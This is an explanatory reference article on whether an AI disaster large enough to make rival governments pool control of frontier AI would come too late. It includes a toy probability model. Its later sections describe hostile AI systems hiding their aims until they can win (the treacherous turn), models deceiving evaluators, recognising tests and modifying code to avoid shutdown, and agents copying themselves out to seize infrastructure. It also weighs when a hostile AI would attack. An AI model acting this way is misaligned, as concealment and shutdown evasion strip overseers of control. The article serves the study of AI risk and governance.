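# Whether an AI catastrophe severe enough to force international control would come too late

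## Why might a disaster big enough to unite governments come too late?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence would go further, far exceeding the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No international body decides what these companies may build.

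Some people who study the dangers of AI think rival states should pool frontier AI development, which here means giving up separate national control to a shared authority that decides what anyone builds. Pooling goes further than a treaty under which each state accepts limits but keeps its own programme. The obstacle to pooling is political, and some people expect that only an AI catastrophe would remove it.

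The severity dilemma is an objection to the expectation that a disaster would unite governments. Severity here means how much harm an incident does, in deaths, damage and lost capacity to govern. According to the objection, an incident that leaves governments functioning well would be too mild to unite them, and one severe enough to unite them would come too late or leave them too weak to act.

### Why governments keep frontier AI national

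Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, observed that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states reluctant to regulate it, and that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. They expected this pressure to grow as the systems improve. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, described one possible result, a US national project that tries to keep powerful AI from adversaries while advancing American systems. If such a project reached superintelligence first, and the system did what its makers wanted, the United States could gain a decisive advantage over every other country and shut down competing projects. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider this strategy extremely dangerous. But a government that believes it could gain such an advantage still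 has a reason to try, which gives its rivals a reason to keep up.

By 2026 the United States and China were competing over AI hardware, commercial ecosystems, military applications and talent, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that accusations of AI theft overshadowed the two countries' talks that September. The Trump administration had earlier pressed Anthropic to disable two models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought further American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

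Stopping alone is unattractive too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

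### The ladder from a hotline to pooling

Governments can cooperate on AI in many ways short of pooling. Ho and colleagues listed several jobs that international bodies might do, including building scientific consensus, setting standards, monitoring compliance, controlling inputs such as chips, and developing frontier AI jointly. The table below ranks the main options by how much control a state surrenders.

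| Step | What states do | What each state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Keep a line open between officials for emergencies | Almost nothing |
| Incident notification | Tell each other when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm | Some secrecy about failures, and so about what its systems can do |
| Shared standards | Agree on tests and safety rules, and apply them at home | Some freedom to set its own rules and pace |
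| Inspection | Let outsiders check data centres, chips and records | Secrecy about commercial and possibly military work |
| Agreed limits | Stay below a common ceiling, for instance on the size of training runs | The option of pulling ahead |
| Pooling | Let a shared authority decide which frontier systems anyone builds | The decision itself |

The steps need not come in exactly this order, and limits would be hard to trust without inspection. But the most demanding steps have much greater drawbacks. Scher and colleagues, who favour strict limits, acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI and that verification could leak sensitive information. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips.

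Most existing international arrangements on AI are weak. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). There is also plenty of discussion. That summer, the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

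### What pooling might look like

International control of AI has a precedent in the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Current proposals for AI differ mainly in whether an international authority would build frontier systems itself.

A joint laboratory is one option. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that member states fund a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful work, and ban frontier training elsewhere in their territory. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, whose leaders would also hold kill switches for the data centres. China would not be a founder, because the proposal presumes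 the United States would refuse to include it, but the founders would encourage it to join. Until China joined, the project would pool only allies' efforts and leave the main rivalry in place.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on all other large training runs. The paper does not address whether this is politically feasible.

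The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted comes closest to a licensing authority. It measures training runs by total arithmetic operations. Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring by a coalition led by the United States and China, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so in practice the authority would license modest systems and stop the training of frontier models.

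None of these has the necessary support today. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist. Forethought thinks an international project is worth designing in detail partly because some event might suddenly change political sentiment. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht criticises a broader habit in AI policy of pitching proposals that are politically untenable now and, when challenged, answering that an AI-driven event will soon make them tenable.

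### The dilemma as an argument

The event that such proposals wait for is a warning shot, an event short of irreversible disaster that makes a larger future danger plain to the public or to those in power. The hope is that it opens a policy window, a short period in which a shock makes large policy changes politically possible. The severity dilemma is an argument that no warning shot can do this for pooling:

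1. Rival governments will not pool control of frontier AI unless an AI disaster drives them to it.
2. Moderate incidents do not drive them that far.
3. Some severe disasters come after the point of no return.
4. Severe disasters that come before the point of no return leave governments too little remaining capacity to set up a joint authority.
5. So pooling comes too late or not at all.

A moderate incident here is one that causes real but contained harm, from a breach without casualties up to a disaster that a state can handle with its normal services. The point of no return is the time after which no government action could bring frontier AI development, or an AI system, back under human control. Remaining capacity is governments' ability to communicate, negotiate, inspect, enforce and be obeyed after a catastrophe.

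One argument for premise 2 is that people get used to things. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) describes the reaction to AI systems that lied to their developers or tried to escape in laboratory tests as more or less a collective shrug. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so small harms may give little idea of large ones. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that a divided public can reframe or dismiss a warning that might once have unified a nation.

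Premise 3 mainly concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot promptly stop. Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." In their view, a system able to beat humanity would not make a clumsy first attempt that left time to shut it down. Guest (2023) argues more mildly in *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* that if AI can already cause a catastrophe short of an existential one, it may be close to being able to cause an existential one, so there could be little time left to act.

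The fourth premise matters most for misuse, which is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. An engineered pandemic could kill millions while every AI system stayed under its operators' control. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) describes how such a pandemic could burden society so heavily that it cannot govern AI, while frontier development continues at nearly its old pace. Governments would then pass the point of no return while they were busy with hospitals and food supplies.

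The argument also depends on how the severity thresholds in premises 2 and 4 compare. Suppose *a* is the lowest severity at which rival governments would pool control, and *b* is the highest at which they still could. The dilemma holds only if *a* is greater than *b*. If *a* is lower, a disaster between the two values would be bad enough to move governments and mild enough to leave them able to act. The value of *b* also depends on the kind of disaster. A death toll that would imply lost control in one case could, in another, result from a terrorist using an AI tool that follows instructions.

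People who expect warnings to work mostly dispute premises 2 and 3. The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argues that flawed AI systems would attack too early and fail, warning humanity while it could still respond. He calls the argument speculation about technology that does not exist. *Preparing for a warning shot* finds the assumption that there would be no meaningful warning weaker than it used to be, because AI capabilities have turned out uneven and progress may be slow enough to show trouble in advance. Another objection to premise 2 is that governments might never respond to one moderate incident with pooling, yet still reach strong controls through a regulatory ratchet, in which each accident adds rules that governments seldom remove.

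Those who expect warnings to fail accept premises 2 and 3, at least for a world as unprepared as the present one. Yudkowsky and Soares allow an exception to premise 2. After the September 11 attacks, the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were ready beforehand.

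People who think no catastrophe is necessary reject premise 1, holding that *a* could be zero. Guest points out that alarm can also come from books, films, persuasive politicians or a steady run of frightening research results. Forethought suggests that governments could reach an agreement out of ordinary interests, with a group of democracies first forming its own coalition and then bargaining with Washington. They could offer money, talent and secure chip supplies, and threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Forethought thinks this is more likely if American leaders come to believe that AI could soon improve itself very fast. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect reject premise 1 too, since they urge governments to halt now without waiting for a disaster, though they want a ban rather than a joint project.

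### Crying wolf

Campaigners for AI safety have had to decide when to press governments to act. If they do so after every minor incident, officials may dismiss them for raising false alarms, but if they wait for a major event, they may act too late.

Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024, *Crying wolf*) found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected that if they gave a warning and nothing happened, others would see them as alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources. If AI experts share that reluctance, they will tend to wait, a mistake that nobody can correct afterwards.

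Yudkowsky and Soares expect each escape attempt by an AI to be less newsworthy than the last, until one succeeds. If they are right, the public would get used to the incidents whether or not anyone raised the alarm, so holding back early warnings may not make later ones more effective. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* therefore recommends building support through petitions, conversations and ties with institutions, so that it depends on people's own understanding of the risk rather than a single event.

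### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about warning shots often mix up whether a warning will come, whether governments will respond to it, and whether their response will go as far as pooling. If titotal is right that flawed systems will attack early and fail, there will be a warning, but governments may still not respond, or may respond without pooling.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for a successful warning. The event must be likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must see AI as its cause and become hostile to further AI development, and a workable policy must be ready. An AI-made pandemic would easily be shocking enough, but its cause might be hard to establish. Rival parties would have to be satisfied that AI caused it and agree on whose AI it was, and investigators have still not settled where COVID-19 came from.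 A pandemic might also fail to create hostility to AI development, because it would give governments a reason to speed up AI for vaccines and disease monitoring.

Governments frightened by a disaster can still fail to agree on a response. Guest defines a risk awareness moment as one after which extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable", and gives three reasons they might not follow. Governments may be unable to implement them in time, or may decide that the benefits of AI are worth the danger. They may also fail to strike a bargain. The United States and China, for example, could both want to restrict training runs but each fear that the other would cheat, and more alarm about AI would not by itself reduce that fear. One of Guest's examples is the Patriot Act, which the United States passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks. It was extreme by the standards of the time,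 but it was a national law and did not require agreement with other countries.

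## At what severity would pooling be most likely?

The thresholds *a* and *b* are a simplification. They imply that governments are unwilling to act just below one death toll and unable to act just above another. In practice, willingness and remaining capacity would probably change gradually, which a simple model can allow for. The model is original to this reference, and its numbers are illustrative rather than estimates.

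For a disaster of severity *s*, the chance of timely pooling is

W(s) × C(s) × T(s)

- W, for willingness, is the chance that rival governments want to pool control after such a disaster.
- C, for capacity, is the chance that they can still set up a joint authority, given that they want one.
- T, for time, is the chance that the point of no return has not passed when they do so, given both.

As in the dilemma, W rises with severity while C and T fall. The chance of pooling is the product of these three chances, so it is very low if any one of them is near zero.

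*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an AI race in which two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. A risk of disaster appears once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety. If the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate risk, either racing or mutual restraint can be stable, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. Fear of a disaster can therefore slow rivals before one happens, which supports the view that no catastrophe is necessary. But a disaster in this model permanently ends both firms' profits, so the model leaves out the incidents that the severity dilemma is about, which the players survive and can respond to.

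### A worked example

| Worst event | W | C | T | Chance of timely pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained breach | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Thousands dead | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.038 |
| A million dead | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| A hundred million dead | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.024 |

On these numbers, pooling is most likely after a disaster that kills about a million people. The chance is 12%, roughly five times the chance after a hundred million deaths. After the larger disaster, governments would very probably want to pool, but C times T is only 0.03, so even if they were certain to want a joint authority, they would have a 3% chance of getting one in time.

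The example therefore contradicts the strict form of the dilemma, in which pooling always fails. But even in the best row, pooling fails about seven times in eight.

The overall chance depends on how likely each disaster is. Suppose the rows have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 of being the worst AI event up to and including the point of no return. Weighting each row's result by its probability and adding gives 0.0045 + 0.0114 + 0.0123 + 0.0024, or about 3%.

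Disasters with thousands of dead contribute almost as much to this total as disasters with a million dead, because they are three times as likely in the example. Raising W for those smaller disasters from 0.05 to 0.20 more than doubles the total, to about 6.5%. Raising W for disasters with a hundred million dead from 0.8 to 1 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Greater willingness adds most after smaller incidents because governments still have the capacity and time to act on it.

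Survey forecasts provide a rough check on how realistic the weights are. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave 70%. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A tenth of humanity is about eight times the toll in the table's last row, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a weight of 0.1 may be too high.

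MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports a more pessimistic survey, in which 272 specialists judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years on current trends. The survey defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. This definition covers both a financial loss that a large state could absorb and a death toll that might cripple a small one. The researchers warned against combining the 18 probabilities, because the categories overlap.

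The weights matter less than the curves. Cutting the weight on a hundred million dead to 0.02 and moving the difference to contained breaches leaves the total at about 3%. No choice of weights can lift the total above 12%, the figure for the best row, so a higher total would require a change in W, C or T.

### Many incidents instead of one

People who hope for a regulatory ratchet could object that the example counts only the worst event. Suppose ten separate incidents each kill thousands of people, and each has an independent 0.038 chance of producing pooling. The chance that at least one produces pooling is 1 − (1 − 0.038)^10, or about 32%. That is much higher than the 12% chance after a single disaster that kills a million people, and far fewer people would die.

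The result depends heavily on the incidents being independent, but people may get used to them, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts. If each incident halves the effect of the next, the chances are 0.038, 0.019, 0.0095 and so on, and the total for ten is only about 7%. Nearly all of that comes from the first three incidents, and a hundred more would add almost nothing.

Incidents could also build on one another. If each made the next 20% more likely to lead to pooling, ten incidents would give a 65% chance of it. *Reactions to extreme events* describes a similar effect in a physics-style model of floods. People change the height of a flood barrier in response to past floods, so earlier extremes determine how high the water must rise to count as extreme. For AI, familiarity with incidents would raise the severity needed for pooling, while each new inspectorate or hotline might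 lower it by making the next step towards pooling smaller.

Another problem with treating the incidents as ten separate draws is that their outcomes may not be independent. A W of 0.05 might mean that each incident has a small chance of persuading governments, depending on who is in office and what else is in the news. It might also mean that there is a 5% chance that thousands of deaths could ever persuade governments. In the second case, ten incidents are hardly more likely to persuade them than one, and the total stays near 4%.

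The time left to act also shrinks with each incident. If T falls in equal steps from 0.8 at the first incident to 0.08 at the tenth, the original 32% drops to just under 20%. A gradual ratchet is useful only if frontier AI development is slow enough for it to work in time.

### When the middle peak disappears

Pooling is most likely at a million dead because W has already risen there, while C and T have not yet fallen far. The severity dilemma holds almost fully if W instead stays near zero until the very worst disasters, at 0.01 for thousands dead and 0.02 for a million, and then jumps to 0.8 for a hundred million. The chance of pooling after a million deaths then falls from 12% to 0.7%. Pooling becomes most likely after a hundred million deaths, but the chance there is only 2.4%, and the overall total is about 1%.

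Some theoretical work suggests that W could be a step like this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states, each of which pauses only if the catastrophe it expects from superintelligence is bad enough to pass a threshold. Below that threshold, a state keeps racing for fear of being overtaken, which is the usual outcome when the two are almost level. An incident that added to a government's fears but left it below the threshold would not change its decision. Pooling would also require both states to pass their thresholds, so the more reluctant one would determine W.

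A step in W is bad news only if it comes after capacity and time run out. If W jumped to 0.8 at thousands dead, the chance of timely pooling at that severity would be about 61%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) casts more doubt on the idea that pooling becomes steadily more likely as severity rises. In its model of a race to artificial general intelligence, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A warning shot that convinces everyone that a disaster would be worse than they thought therefore barely changes the pressure to get there first. If each player rates its own chances above its rival's, the warning speeds up the race. It slows the race only if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance by imposing liability for harm.

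The cancellation assumes that the players must either lead or follow. Pooling would give them a third option, so the result suggests that fear alone may not raise W, at least until someone proposes a workable joint arrangement.

Evidence from natural disasters also counts against a smooth curve. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries' experience of floods, storms and other hazards in 2007–2011 with changes in their disaster policies over the following four years. Policy improvement had very weak and slightly negative correlations with both the number of events and their severity, measured by deaths, people affected or economic losses. Chile and Japan, both rich countries, had disasters that were similarly severe relative to their own histories, but Chile reported large policy improvements and Japan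 almost none.

This study tests the example's two assumptions, that worse disasters move governments more and that the effects of repeated disasters add up, and supports neither. But it is a limited guide to AI. Governments graded their own progress, and the study measured severity against each country's past, so 21 deaths counted as an unusually bad period for Australia. It covers nothing like a million deaths from a new technology, and it concerns policies that a country can adopt alone. It is therefore better evidence that W is flat at low severities than that it stays flat at high ones.

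### Cause and blame

The most important factor the model leaves out is what causes the disaster. Its T of 0.5 for a million dead could be an average of 0.9 for misuse and 0.1 for loss of control.

If the two causes are equally likely and governments respond to both in the same way, the estimate stays at the table's 12%. But loss of control would probably do more than misuse to convince governments that AI development itself is the danger. Suppose W is 0.6 after loss of control and 0.1 after misuse, which still averages 0.35. The chance of timely pooling is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.042 after loss of control and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.063 after misuse. The average is about 5%, less than half of that 12%, although the average W, C and T are unchanged.

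The disasters most likely to persuade governments to pool are also the most likely to come too late, which is why the definition of T includes the words "given both". In this example, T is about 0.21 among the disasters after which governments want to pool, so using the average of 0.5 would be far too optimistic.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a reason to expect this pattern. A disaster that humanity can recover from would almost certainly involve an AI much weaker than superintelligence, so people could draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist tricked an AI into helping make a bioweapon, AI companies could argue that the trick worked only because the AI was too dumb to notice, and that the remedy is a smarter AI.

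Forecasters have found it hard to say even whether deadly warnings would make the future safer. In spring 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues questioned 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. One topic was an escalation in which AI systems caused two separate events with large and growing death tolls by 2030. Without such events, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a collapse without recovery by 2100 was about 23%. With them, it rose to 37% in one version of the question and fell to 17% in another. The sceptics' median rose in both versions, from 0.1% to 0.32% and 1.3%.

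Deadly incidents would be evidence that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, which lowers T, and would give governments a reason to act, which raises W. The study has too few participants to show which effect is larger, but the worried group's two answers suggest that the effects are close in size.

Blame matters too, but the model omits it. If an American system killed people in China, Beijing might treat the disaster as an attack, and a more severe incident would then make a joint authority less likely. A death toll is also a poor measure of lost capacity. A cyberattack that killed few people but cut communications for weeks could reduce C more than a pandemic with many more victims.

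The weights and the curves are also related. Some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected smaller warning events to bring protective rules before any catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a higher W after minor incidents would make the worst disasters less likely.

### What evidence each curve needs

Estimating W requires knowing how rival governments have responded to incidents of different sizes, and whether any of them went beyond national rules and gave up control. The AI incidents of 2026 are the most direct evidence for the low end of the curve. Nuclear accidents and pandemics can provide evidence for higher severities, and a series of accidents in one industry can show whether governments responded more or less strongly to the second than to the first.

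For C, the useful evidence is how soon states that have been through wars, epidemics or collapses of infrastructure could again negotiate with rivals, send inspectors and enforce an agreement at home. At least two governments would have to recover that far, and they might recover at different speeds.

T depends mostly on technical evidence about what an AI must be able to do to cause mass death, with or without human help, and whether its operators could still shut down a system with those abilities. It also depends on how quickly a joint authority can be set up compared with the pace of frontier AI development. Past disasters are a poor guide to the technical questions because a reactor or a virus cannot plan to prevent its own shutdown.

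## Would an AI able to cause mass death already be beyond control?

An AI system might become able to kill millions of people while its operators could still shut it down. A disaster during that stage could warn governments in time. But the stage might be very short, or a hostile system might wait to attack until nobody could stop it.

### The capability-threshold argument

Yudkowsky and Soares give the pessimistic answer in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start by claiming that harm does not grow in proportion to capability. They point out that primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon. Anyone who judged primates by how far they had travelled toward the moon would have seen no progress for millions of years, followed by a sudden landing.

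Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a hostile AI clever enough to defeat humanity would behave well until it expected to win. It would foresee that a failed attack would expose it and lead its operators to shut it down or retrain it. They therefore expect any AI disaster that people survive to come from a much weaker system, and fear that people would draw the wrong lesson from it, such as that AI needs to be smarter.

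The argument allows for a stage in which an AI system could kill many people but could not survive the response. It implies that a capable hostile system would kill nobody during that stage, so governments would have nothing to react to.

Even a visible failure might teach AI developers little. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. Six of the seven spacecraft that NASA later sent to land on the moon got there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot trace a failure to its cause in this way because nobody understands the inside of a model well enough, so developers retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares can imagine people learning from an AI that nearly escaped, but their scenario assumes tight monitoring and an international coalition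 already at work, while the severity dilemma is about governments that have no such coalition.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the idea that a hostile AI would hide its aims. The excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* illustrates the idea with a story in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment, where it behaves better as it gets smarter, so they release it. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation".

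In this story, early accidents make the final disaster more likely. The public draws a reasonable conclusion from good data, but the conclusion stops being true when a mistake is most dangerous. This is a problem for anyone relying on successive accidents to tighten regulation, because a stronger system that hid how dangerous it was might pass tests designed after accidents with weaker ones.

*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI research website Alignment Forum, distinguishes the ability to take things by force from the ability to resist shutdown. A system that cannot take things by force gets more by trading with people than by fighting them, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act once it could win a fight.

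Bostrom adds that a system could become dangerous without having planned it from the start. One that aims to make its sponsor happy might serve the sponsor well until it became clever enough to realise that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. A system might even accept being shut down if it expected its successor to have similar goals. It could then malfunction in a way that gave the engineers investigating the failure false confidence in the next design.

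A hostile AI's first serious takeover attempt could succeed even if all its abilities grew slowly. To succeed, it must be able to take over, to deceive people, and to judge whether a takeover would work. If the abilities to deceive and judge developed first, the AI could hide its intentions until it expected to win, as mutineers on a ship do. But some mutinies fail because a sailor talks, and an AI's plan could also leak if it depended on other systems or human helpers.

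AI systems already show parts of this behaviour. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in his November lectures in Toronto that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and adjust what they do (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In research settings, models have also deceived evaluators and modified code to avoid shutdown, Mariami Tkeshelashvili says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). These cases support Bostrom's claim that systems can conceal things. They also count against the idea that systems will wait, since these ones acted while researchers could still catch them.

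### Would a seized data centre be warning enough?

In an online discussion of warning shots, one participant described asking an AI researcher what would change their mind. The researcher said that an AI taking control of a data centre would. The participant replied that this would probably be too late.

A scenario of Christiano's shows why an AI able to cause mass death might already be beyond control. As Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of it and copies itself out, billions of copies take over internet infrastructure, and they then overthrow the US government. The agents seize computers early in that takeover, so proof of the danger would arrive during the attack.

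But people can cut the power to a data centre. If the system had not yet copied itself elsewhere, its operators might end the incident within the hour, and governments would have an unusually clear warning. The reply is therefore too pessimistic unless the system has already spread or could stop anyone reaching the switch. A failed attempt to copy itself elsewhere would come sooner and could be almost as convincing a warning, provided that somebody noticed it and could show that the system had deliberately got round its safeguards.

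Strong evidence may still leave many people unmoved. The sceptics whom Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues questioned in 2023 said they would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if evaluators found an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Many governments would still regard a 1% risk over a century as a problem for later.

### Why hostile systems might attack too early

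titotal argues that the timing of the first attack depends on the worst forecaster among the hostile systems, and he built some toy simulations to show it. A thousand hostile systems each estimate how many years of preparation they need for a good chance of victory. The right answer is ten years, and the estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The system with the lowest estimate attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years, when it is nowhere near ready. With ten systems, the first attack typically comes after 7.5 years. With only three, the first attacker is sometimes properly prepared, but it is about equally likely to be four or more years early.

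In another version, developers release systems over five years, and the later ones plan better and need less time. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years, from a system that is 7.6 years too optimistic. The better systems arrive too late to prevent the early ones from revealing the danger.

These results depend on the systems making independent mistakes. Models trained by similar methods on similar data would probably share many of their errors. If 90% of the variance in the thousand estimates is common to all of them, the first attack comes after about eight years on average, and the first attacker is fully prepared in roughly one case in seven. Shared errors therefore weaken titotal's argument but do not defeat it.

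Hostile systems would also have reasons to hurry. Developers frequently retrain and replace models, so a system that waited could have its goals changed or be replaced before it acted. Another AI with different aims might strike first. titotal adds that a system that valued victory highly enough might act on a one-in-a-million chance of success. A commenter in the forum discussion *Can the AI afford to wait* expects systems to vary, with some trying to break out early whether or not that is rational. Another replies that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity will probably behave quite rationally. The two views are compatible if the reckless attempts come from systems too weak to succeed, and people who hope for a warning need that to be the case.

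Uneven abilities make such attempts more likely. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). The same month, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that during 2027 AIs would become able to control robots for simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). A system could be far better than any human at mathematics and still misjudge how an army, a police force or a power company would respond to it.

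Christiano, by contrast, thinks that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left humans little chance of controlling it. Skill at hacking, persuasion and planning might be enough, even if the system were bad at physical tasks such as laundry.

If progress is gradual, there could be several failures of increasing size. In an earlier online exchange, one AI researcher gave rough odds, assuming that progress would be continuous and that nobody would have solved the underlying problem in time. The researcher gave a 90% chance that AI systems would deliberately commit something like embezzlement, 60% that they would commit a major act such as blowing up a building, and 20% that they would try to take over the world and fail. On these odds, serious warnings are likely, but a failed takeover attempt, which would reveal the danger most clearly, is unlikely.

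titotal accepts two limits to his case. An extremely rapid rise in capability, which he considers very unlikely, could take systems from harmless to unstoppable before any of them blundered. And an incompetent attack might reassure people, since the system worst at judging its own strength would probably also be bad at attacking.

### Deaths that no AI planned

The threshold argument assumes that the AI chooses when to attack, but in cases of misuse, a person does. A terrorist with a working AI-designed pathogen has no reason to wait until the AI could defeat humanity. Even a friendly AI could accidentally cause a warning shot if people used it incompetently, as titotal points out.

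Mass death can therefore happen well before the point of no return. Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that people would draw the wrong lessons still applies, and so does Guest's concern that an AI able to cause an existential catastrophe may follow soon afterwards. The time left after a misuse disaster depends on how fast frontier AI is improving when it happens.

### Christiano on timing and warnings

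Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In November 2026, speaking as a private citizen, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put the risk of an AI takeover over the same period closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he told a Toronto audience that the risk over the next three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed.

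Christiano does not expect a clear signal. In the interview, he doubted that risk assessment and governance were mature enough to notice when things started to go wrong, or to respond properly. Years earlier, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that people would probably not agree that AI was catastrophically risky until it already posed a meaningful existential risk each year, and that even then the world might respond unproductively. He has long expected AI progress to be fairly gradual, so his doubts about warnings do not depend on a sudden leap.

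In Toronto he went further and said the field had already seen "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". That makes it hard to treat a future disaster as the signal to begin preparing. He described AI going from moderate effects to "superhuman" within a few months. Gibbs reported that he wants developers to slow down now until they have the means to slow down later. He also warned that if an AI resisted a shutdown, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, a company or the government. A government with the right evidence might then still struggle to win public support for acting on it.

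Christiano's immediate proposal is narrower than pooling. He thinks developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which could take six to 12 months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He admits that few people share this view. If a developer slowed down for safety while its security was still poor, a rival state could steal its work and continue it.

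### How fast is AI improving, and how long do treaties take?

Christiano's timetable is short partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He also worries that AI increasingly automates AI development, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, governments could have much less time than past progress suggests.

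According to the paraphrase in Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this kind of recursive self-improvement in a few years, based on internal results. He also believes that OpenAI cannot manage the danger alone and that international coordination is necessary.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful, but still expected superintelligence by 2030. In the November debate that Patel hosted, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, gave more than 50%. Erdil's median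 date for full automation is 2040.

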